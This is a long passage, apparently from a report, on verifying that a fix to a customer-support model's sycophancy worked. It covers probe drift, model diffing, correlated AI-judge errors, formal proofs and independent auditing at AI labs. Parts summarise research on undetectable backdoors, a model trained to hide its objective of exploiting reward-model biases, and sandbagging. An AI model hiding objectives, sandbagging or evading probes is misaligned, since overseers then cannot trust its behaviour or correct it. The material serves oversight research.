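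Across all the updates, probes for private information had a large fall in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for requests that a model should refuse. Fine-tuning on privacy data did the most damage to the privacy probes, but safety fine-tuning left the refusal probes fairly stable. The topic of a repair is therefore a poor guide to whether the probe for that topic still works.

Measuring how far the activations have moved is not enough to show whether a probe still works. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in successor models, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. By contrast, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10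 on a small model after fine-tuning on refusals. Shire and Kim compare their own small changes with the larger ones and say that the difference is unexplained. Until someone explains it, engineers have to test their own probe on their own model.

The most complete failure comes from Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, who worked with small experimental models. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, in all three runs. The information was still there, in a different arrangement, and an affine map could undo the change:

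$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + c$$

Here $A$ is a table of numbers that rotates and stretches the new activations, and $c$ shifts them. Dingeto fitted the map to about 7,000 pairs of activations, which needed no labels. Each pair came from the two models processing the same text. Applying the old probe to the mapped activations restored its performance in all nine cases, including pairs of separately trained models. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

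Duan got similar results on larger models. Realignment of this kind repaired all 111 degraded probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. But realigned probes still need a threshold check. In Shire and Kim's tests, one type of map left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and a pure rotation did so in 13.

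Realignment also has a risk specific to verification. The map is meant to reproduce the activations of the old model, which had the flaw. If the retailer fitted the map on the 1,200 flagged conversations, it might reproduce the old signs of sycophancy even if the repair had removed them. Fitting it on conversations about parcel tracking or shop opening hours would be safer.

Sometimes no map can help because the information is gone. This happened when Dingeto trained models to make their activations resemble a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Freshly trained probes failed too, so fitting one is a good way to tell whether information has been rearranged or lost.

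### Running known cases through the repaired model

Laboratories check an instrument with controls, which are samples whose correct reading they already know. A positive control contains what they are looking for and a negative control doesn't. The equivalents here are cases known to be flawed and cases known to be sound.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the idea to test questions. As a negative control, Kaplan asked the same model the same questions twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a change of that size could easily be noise. As positive controls, Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from 0 to 100%.

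The instrument detected the flaw in an easy positive control but not in a harder one. After training on only harmful advice, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer 12 points less often than after training on correct advice. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Kaplan had let the model reason before answering, and with reasoning switched off, the model trained on three-quarters harmful advice did 30 points worse. Positive controls should therefore include weak forms of the flaw and cover every setting in which people will use the model.

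A report of "no change" should also include the smallest change the test could have detected. Kaplan defines this as 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detection. It was about 3 points for the resource questions with reasoning on, but 11 to 23 points for a set of 35 harmful requests, so a sizeable change there could have gone unnoticed. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

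The retailer's engineers could check their probe as follows:

1. Gather replies that reviewers have confirmed as flawed or sound, and that played no part in training the probe. The sound ones should include difficult cases, such as the model rightly agreeing that the limit is 30 days. (Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.)
2. Run the same replies through the old and repaired models. For each model, record the old probe's AUROC and the shares of flawed and sound replies that it flags.
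3. Re-set the threshold on a separate batch of sound replies, and count again how many flawed replies the probe catches.
4. Fit a fresh probe to the repaired model's activations, using the original 400 training conversations, and test it on the same replies as the old one.

Comparing the two probes shows how to treat the old one's clean result:

| Old probe on the known cases | Fresh probe | What to do |
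|---|---|---|
| Ranks them well, threshold still right | Ranks them well | Keep the result, and use the newly measured miss rate |
| Ranks them well, threshold wrong | Ranks them well | Re-set the threshold and repeat the verification |
| Ranks them badly | Ranks them well | Discard the result and use the fresh or realigned probe |
| Ranks them badly | Ranks them badly | Discard the result and find another kind of check |

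Whichever row applies, the engineers still have to run a working probe on the replies that the repaired model writes itself.

### Finding flawed cases after the flaw has gone

If the repair worked, the model no longer writes flawed replies, so the engineers need another source of positive controls. The easiest one to use is the old model. The engineers feed its flawed replies to the repaired model as text and run the probe on the resulting activations. The labels still apply, because whether a reply confirms a false statement doesn't depend on which model processes it. They would not apply to a probe that reads only the customer's message and predicts what the model will do, since the repaired model may behave differently. The weakness of this method is that reading a sycophantic reply may produce different activations from writing one.

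The engineers could instead instruct the repaired model to agree with everything the customer says, but such cases are hard to interpret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain this problem for strategic deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model that plays a deceptive character on request may not intend to deceive anyone. A prompt may also change what the model believes. If the retailer's instructions implied that the limit really was 90 days, the model would be misinformed rather than sycophantic.

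A third source is a copy of the repaired model that the engineers fine-tune until the flaw returns, much as they would plant flaws to measure how far two checks overlap. The copy writes flawed replies, and the engineers can vary the strength of the flaw as Kaplan did. But the extra training changes the activations again, so it should be as light as possible. Smith and colleagues think that models made this way are promising, but that it is still difficult to establish what a model believes or intends. This is easier for the retailer, because reviewers can recognise sycophancy by comparing a reply with the returns policy.

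Using at least two of these sources seems best. If the probe catches 90% of the old replies but only 50% of those from the retrained copy, the engineers should plan on the lower figure.

### Old labels in a fresh probe

A newly trained probe usually differs from the old one only in its weights. Like the updated probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, it is trained on the old labels, so any mistakes in those labels remain.

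The retailer's reviewers, for instance, counted only an explicit "yes" as confirmation, so they marked implicit confirmations, such as sending a return label for boots bought too long ago, as sound. A new probe trained on their labels will learn to do the same, just as the old one did. Both probes could score 0.95 on the held-out conversations and agree with each other almost perfectly, because the labels on those conversations contain the same mistake.

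Resetting the threshold can make this worse. If 5% of the supposedly sound replies are silent confirmations and the probe gives them high scores, the engineers will treat them as false alarms and raise the threshold until most of them pass. So before refitting anything, reviewers should reread a sample of both groups, including the highest-scoring sound replies, and check them against the written description of the flaw and the current returns policy.

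## Choosing a second technical channel

Since a new probe can repeat the mistakes in the old labels, the retailer's engineers need evidence from another source. The table compares seven channels with the original diagnosis, in which a probe read the activations from live conversations.

| Channel | What it reads | What it shares with the diagnosis | Surviving flaws it can reveal | What it misses | Cost |
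|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh behavioural tests | Replies to new prompts written from the flaw's description | Usually the source of labels and the people | Wrong replies on new topics, wordings and languages | Situations the writers didn't think of | Days of reviewers' time |
| Other readings of activations | A new probe, or a tool that splits activations into features | Definition, labels, people, often the conversations | Signs of the flaw that the old probe can't pick up | Anything the labels wrongly count as sound | Hours, once labels exist |
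| Causal interventions | How replies change when engineers alter the activations | The same as a probe, if a probe supplies the direction | A flaw that is dormant but still works | Flaws that work through other activations | Days of specialist work |
| Before-and-after comparison | Differences between the old and repaired models | The people who interpret it | Side effects, and repairs that taught something too narrow | Whatever the repair left unchanged | Hours, with both models to hand |
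| Training-data records | What the model learned from, including the repair data | The people, and the labels on the repair data | Topics that the repair data left out | What the model made of the data | Little, if someone kept the records |
| Deployment records | Complaints, refunds and disputes | Almost nothing | Flaws nobody thought to test for | Rare flaws, and ones customers don't notice | Weeks of waiting, and some harm to customers |
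| Formal proof | The weights and a mathematical statement of the property | The definition | Any violation within the stated range of inputs | Anything outside the statement | Heavy computation, and out of reach for a chatbot |

### Replies, activations and records

Fresh behavioural tests are the most direct check, because the engineers want to verify a claim about replies. The prompt writers should work from the written description of the flaw without reading the 1,200 flagged conversations. Otherwise the new prompts will probably resemble the old ones.

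Causal interventions can show whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. The engineers could push the repaired model's activations along the probe's direction while it answers a customer. If it starts confirming false statements again, that signal can still cause the flaw in the repaired model. They would need a control, such as equally hard pushes in several random directions, because a hard enough push in almost any direction will spoil a reply.

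*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) contains an experiment of this kind. The researchers ran ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Adding more of that difference made the fine-tuned models write text like their fine-tuning data, even in answer to unrelated prompts. Removing it made them worse on that data and better on unrelated text, so the models were using it. (Researchers also use a related method, activation patching, to score unlearning.)

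Training-data records can help engineers decide what to test, though they can't show what the model learned. If 95% of the fine-tuning conversations concern return periods and none are in Spanish, the engineers can next write prompts on other topics and in Spanish.

Deployment records are nearly independent of everything the engineers have done, but they arrive late. A customer who hears that she has 90 days to return her boots may discover the mistake only when she brings them back on day 60. Complaints about old conversations will therefore keep arriving for two months after a perfect repair, and a first month with few complaints is weak evidence that the repair worked. The engineers should sort complaints by the date of the conversation and wait until customers have had time to discover any mistake.

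### Comparing the model before and after the repair

Barez and colleagues point out that sycophancy and similar behaviours often arise during fine-tuning, which is one reason to examine what fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this model diffing. A simple version needs only the models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract one model's logits from the other's:

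$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is a stretch of text and $v$ is a token that might follow it. With the suggested settings, an engineer does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary documents, notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts which tokens come up most often overall.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, and then to hide those beliefs. One pass over ordinary text brought up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One token was "chocolate", which matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched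 a belief about replies in Spanish. The retailer should therefore run the comparison on text in every language its customers use.

Kocher and colleagues found a third of 52 hidden behaviours without asking the model any targeted questions, which is impressive, but they had the list of beliefs and could match tokens to it. An engineer without a list would have to interpret a page of words. However, they report that an AI agent described fine-tuned models more accurately when it had the tokens than when it could only question the models.

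The traces may also be weaker in ordinary practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the bias in the activations. Kocher and colleagues' method outperformed the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

Other methods compare internal features. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested one on ten models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 9 billion parameters, and isolated directions in the activations that caused the behaviours. But engineers may not need such a complex method. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that using a language model to describe the differences in behaviour worked about as well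 as a method based on internal features.

All these methods find only changes, so they can miss a flaw that the repair left in place. If the support model agreed with customers' false statements about warranties before the repair and still does, comparing the two models won't reveal the problem. The engineers can avoid this by deciding in advance where a change should appear. For example, they could give both models false statements about warranties and check whether the repaired model is more likely to produce the tokens that begin a correction. If it is more likely to do so for return periods but not for warranties, the repair was too narrow.

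### Proving that a property holds

A test covers the inputs that someone tried, whereas formal verification covers every input in a stated range. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a property $\psi$, the aim is to prove

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

For an image classifier, $X$ might be all versions of one photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and $\psi$ might be the condition that the label stays the same.

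Most current tools calculate bounds, starting with the range of each input and working out the range that each later number could take. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and difference, and the next adds those two results. The total is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. A tool that keeps only the range of each number finds that the sum and difference each lie between −2 and 2, and concludes that the total lies between −4 and 4.

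Loose bounds never lead a tool to approve a false property, but they can leave it unable to prove a true one. Better tools track how each number depends on the original inputs. When that isn't enough, they split the range and try each piece separately, which takes exponentially long in the worst case.

Memory is the other limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work across two graphics processors and completed a proof for ResNet-large, a network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into 100 classes. In a memory test, they also calculated bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer. Calculating those bounds is also much less than proving a useful property of a deep network that size.

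The benchmarks in the field's 2026 annual competition include VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tool earns 10 points for settling a property correctly, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. They also note that many tools' proofs assume exact arithmetic. Computers round, so when the network runs, its result for an input very close to the boundary can differ from what was proved.

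Proofs are harder for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token messages. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one, so a proof is practical only when the inputs have structure the verifier can exploit. The retailer also has no formula for "confirms a false statement". It could still move the riskiest step out of the model by having ordinary code calculate the return deadline from the date of purchase. Engineers can prove properties of that code, but they would still have to test whether the model passes the date on correctly.

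### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Fresh behavioural tests produce more replies than reviewers can easily read, so many teams use a second language model to grade them. This AI judge isn't a new channel, because it grades the same replies a human reviewer would read. Its value as a check depends on whether its mistakes overlap with those of the model it grades and of any other AI used in the diagnosis.

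Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models with nothing obvious in common.

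This measure ignores questions that only one of the models got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use one that covers every question:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own stated probabilities. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the probability that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and are certain of every answer. Unrelated models would agree 82% of the time, with both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If these two agree 91% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more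 often than unrelated models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues found that $\kappa_p$ rose with capability across 130 models, even between models from different developers. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves by accepting wrong answers the judges would also have given. If the retailer grades its support model with a close relative, it should expect somewhat inflated scores.

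Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to judges, including much newer models, that picked the better of two replies.

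| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models plus the five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

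In Kohli's experiment, a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94%. The actual panel did no better than its best member, which scored 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

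The table also shows why low correlation isn't enough. The small open models' errors were fairly independent but numerous, and three leading models with highly correlated errors were far more accurate. A retailer choosing a second judge therefore cares most about the joint miss rate, the share of flawed models that both checks would pass, which it can measure with planted flaws. The correlations in the table can't replace that measurement because they come from single judgements on other tasks.

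Still, mixing strong and weak judges seems worth trying. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, compared with about 0.4 between two leading models, whether or not the same company made both.

### Solving the problem again

Overlap should be greatest when a model checks its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The agents checked their first complete solution more than 99% of the time, but detected only 61.43% of the incorrect ones. When an agent's check found no error, the solution was correct 51.52% of the time. That figure is low partly because many first solutions were wrong. The agents' error reports were much more reliable, since 92.65% of the solutions they flagged were incorrect.

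In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six fairly small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge, in a fresh conversation, whether each answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Every model was also more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

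To test whether seeing the first answer was swaying the judge, the researchers hid it and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. This figure covers only answers the researchers already knew were wrong, so it isn't the failure rate of re-solving across all questions.

A more detailed count covers 1,503 wrong answers. Re-solving produced a correct answer for 125 of them (8.3%) and repeated the error or something compatible with it for 75.7%. This is lower than 79.0% because it leaves out new answers that a separate grading had marked correct. The other 16.0% were different errors or unclear. Hiding the first answer removes one shared influence, but the same model still interprets the same image and usually goes wrong in the same place.

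A narrower question helped. When the re-solved answer disagreed with one that the model had accepted, the researchers found the smallest visible difference between the two. If one answer put a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, for instance, the question would be which side the shadow was on. The researchers then put this question to the model with the image but without either answer, and a fixed rule turned its response into a verdict.

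This check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted (2,809 cases) but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones (1,064 cases). The model improved its results overall by checking itself, though it still missed about three-quarters of the errors it had accepted.

Jin and colleagues then built a fuller version, which accepted only 39.5% of wrong answers. Their averages imply that it also accepted fewer right answers, about 62% compared with 84% for ordinary self-checking. It was more useful when the model revised its answers over five rounds of its own feedback. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking but stayed at 41.3% with the new check, which prevented the decline without improving the answers.

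The retailer can apply the same idea to text. The engineers could show an AI judge only the reply and ask what return deadline the reply gives, or whether it includes a return label. A few lines of code would then compare the answer with the date of purchase and the 30-day limit. If the engineers instead asked the judge whether the reply was correct, it would have to redo the support model's whole task and would see the customer's false statement while doing so. The judge can still misread a reply, so reviewers should grade a few hundred of the same replies to measure how often it does.

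### Repairs that don't depend on finding the flaw

Some flaws may be impossible to find by testing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible test of the model's behaviour will find. A backdoor is a hidden way to make the model misbehave on chosen inputs. The retailer has no such adversary, but the result makes repairs that don't require finding the flaw more attractive.

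One option is to retrain the model without the data that caused the flaw. Suppose the engineers find in the training records that the support model learned from 3,000 old transcripts in which staff gave in to customers. They could return to a version saved before that training and repeat the training from there without the transcripts. The new model can't have learned anything from them, regardless of the result from a probe, and the training record is the evidence for this.

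The guarantee covers only the transcripts, so the model could still learn to agree with customers from other data, or from ratings in which customers reward agreement. The guarantee also assumes that the records are complete and that there are no copies of the transcripts elsewhere in the training data. If the engineers used the probe to decide which transcripts to remove, the guarantee doesn't cover any that the probe missed.

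Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a more surprising method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They show that for some tasks it is possible to remove a backdoor without ever detecting it. The simplest case is a task whose correct answers follow a linear rule, so that $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$. To get the answer for $x$, the user never gives $x$ to the model. The user picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x + r$ and about $r$, and subtracts:

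$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

Suppose the arithmetic wraps around, like hours on a clock, so that $x + r$ is as random as $r$. An attacker who has prepared a bad answer for $x$ gains nothing, because the model receives two random-looking inputs instead of $x$. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. Repeating the subtraction with new values of $r$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which inputs the model gets wrong.

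The guarantee comes from the structure of the task and from the model being right on most inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to polynomials and some other mathematically simple functions. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in customer support, where there is no way to add a random conversation to a customer's question and subtract it from the reply. Of the two options, retraining is the realistic one for the retailer.

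### Choosing for the support model

A reasonable rule is to pick the channel that shares the fewest of the six things with the diagnosis: the definition of the flaw, the test cases, the optimisation target, the instrument, the source of labels and the people. A channel qualifies only if it can reveal the kind of flaw that might have survived and it didn't guide the repair, since independence in other respects can't make up for having guided the repair.

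| Candidate check | What it shares with the diagnosis | Number shared |
|---|---|---|
| New probe with the old labels and conversations | Definition, test cases, instrument, labels, people | 5 |
| AI judge grading new replies to the 1,200 conversations against the help page | Test cases, labels, people | 3 |
| Fresh prompts, with reviewers grading replies against the help page | Labels, people | 2 |
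| General before-and-after comparison | People | 1 |
| Complaints, sorted by date of conversation | None | 0 |

The general comparison scores well but fails the first condition, because it can't reveal a flaw that the repair left unchanged. It is still worth running to detect side effects. Complaints score best, but they arrive only after customers have used the repaired model, and they take about two months to become informative.

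The best choice before release is therefore the fresh prompts, and the retailer can easily make them more independent. Reviewers can grade against the policy team's current rules instead of the help page, which removes the shared source of labels. Staff who handle complaints can write the prompts and grade the replies, since they have little in common with the repair team except an employer. Using outside auditors would remove that link too. If the replies pass, the retailer can release the model to a small share of customers and use their complaints as a further check.

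The count is only a proxy for how often both checks miss the same flaw. If the engineers have already planted flaws in copies of the model, they should run the fresh prompts on the copies that the probe passed and trust that result over the count.

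## Bringing in independent people and organisations

If the same engineers use a new tool, they are still testing their own idea of the flaw. The retailer's engineers think of it as the model agreeing with false statements. An auditor who hasn't seen their ticket might read a few hundred conversations and notice a customer who writes, "I'll bring the boots back after my trip, in two months." The model wishes her a good trip and doesn't warn her that she will be too late for a refund. Prompts based on the engineers' description wouldn't cover this case, because she makes no claim about the returns policy.

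An outside auditor also has no stake in the fix. Suppose 300 test replies include six like "that should be fine, but do check with the shop". An engineer who needs to close the ticket could, in good faith, grade all six as sound and report no failures, while an auditor might count them as failures and report a 2% failure rate. A written rule for borderline replies, agreed before anyone reads them, would remove some of this difference. It wouldn't help with the customer who is going on a trip, because nobody on the team has thought of her.

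### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Builders of spacecraft and other critical systems often have a separate organisation check their software, a practice called independent verification and validation. The engineering standard on the subject, IEEE 1012, distinguishes three kinds of independence.

Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. They may share a tool if a separate version would cost too much, but they should first test it for faults that could hide errors in the product. An auditor who has to use the retailer's probe would first run it on replies already known to be flawed or sound before trusting a result that shows no flaw. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended work in which other teams apply their own methods, which is technical independence in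 this sense.

Managerial independence means the verifiers decide what to examine, how and when, and can report without the developer's approval. For a language model, that includes choosing which saved versions to test and which transcripts to read.

Financial independence, which means that the developer doesn't control the verifiers' budget, seems to be the hardest kind to arrange. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that no settled funding system exists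 yet. The retailer could make its auditor partly independent financially by paying it from a budget that the model's managers don't control, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

IEEE 1012 calls verification "integrated" when verifiers work alongside developers and give them quick feedback, and warns that this can weaken technical independence. AI companies call much the same arrangement "embedded", but the standard uses that word for checks by the developer's own staff, which have very little independence of any kind.

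### The blind auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find a flaw that nobody had described to them, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score replies during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model went on to exploit others that it had only read about, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models liked. They also trained it not to admit this. (The Llama model in which Kocher and colleagues found traces of 52 false beliefs follows the same design.)

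Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to explain the cause. They knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included splitting activations into readable features, provoking the model in conversation and searching the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find the objective.

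Greater access probably helped a lot, but only one team had restricted access, so the result can't separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. In a later study, the researchers already knew the answer and found that the model revealed more when they had it write the user's side of a conversation. The agent in *AuditBench* succeeded with a similar technique. The fourth team may therefore have lacked a technique as well as access.

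Blind searches can also fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and left others sound, and a second team could not reliably tell them apart. Including sound models is important because an auditor who expects to find a problem may see one in every model.

The retailer could use a similar game to check its repair. It would give the auditors a set of unlabelled models containing the original, the repaired one, a few known to be sound and five copies known to still have the flaw. The auditors would say which ones mislead customers. Suppose they clear the repaired model and catch four of the five flawed copies. A miss rate of 20% and the earlier 40% chance of a failed repair would leave an 11.8% chance that the flaw remains. But with only five copies, the true miss rate could be as high as 66%, which would leave about a 30% chance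 that the flaw remains.

It is harder to decide how much to tell the auditors. If they know nothing about the repair, they may find a flaw that has moved somewhere the engineers never looked. But they are also more likely to miss the original flaw, since the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, as Sheshadri and colleagues found. Training records complicate the decision because they are among the most useful evidence, but a folder of conversations about return periods would reveal what the engineers were fixing. The retailer could start with an uninformed search, then hand over the records and the written description of the flaw for a direct test. Finding nothing in the first stage should be treated as only weak evidence that the flaw is fixed.

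### Outside checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its findings. Anthropic's tests found some sycophancy in every model from both companies except OpenAI's o3. The exchange let each company have its models tested under another team's assumptions with little effort. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that designing such tests involves too many choices for one research team to explore alone. But a competitor has a stake in the results, and two companies that train similar models in similar ways may well overlook similar flaws.

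In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what those terms can mean in practice. METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to disclose the redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

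In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR and Transluce, both nonprofits; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; and Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the frozen-copy probes. OpenAI can ask all of them to redact confidential information or delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe how their other terms differ.

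In December, the White House set a deadline, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

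| Check | Scope | Redaction and delay | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Each company chose its own tests, for models already public | Each company published its own findings | Whole models |
| METR at Anthropic | METR has access like that of the company's own risk teams | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | Risks from the company's models and research |
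| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed claims, such as that training did not reward subversion | OpenAI can't request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable | Training, safety tests and internal use |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, within which METR sets the priorities | OpenAI's general terms | Misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's monitors missed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more access | No published results on internal-only models | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
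| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | OpenAI's general terms | Model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| White House auditors | "Model safety" | Not covered by the deadline | Models in general |

None of these assessors has the job of confirming that a particular repair worked. Apollo Research probably comes closest. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming, and Apollo's new team will see records of training interventions. Transluce will check OpenAI's instruments, which helps anyone who uses them to verify a fix. OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to improve the models, which makes Goodfire part of the diagnosis, so someone else should verify any repair that follows.

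Outsiders may have a good reason to judge so broadly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science doesn't yet support talk of "auditing", because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to disprove them. Repairs seem a good place to start, because "the model no longer confirms false statements about our policies" is far easier to test than "the model is safe".

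### What insiders see and what they inherit

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good argument for giving outside evaluators access to unpublished material. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR read both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but added that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public report would have had much less reason to raise that possibility.

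An insider can also see how a model was developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is especially strong for repairs. Passing the retailer's probe is much weaker evidence of a fix if the engineers tuned the repair to that probe. An auditor could not tell from the finished model whether they had, and would need the training records or a frank conversation with an engineer to find out.

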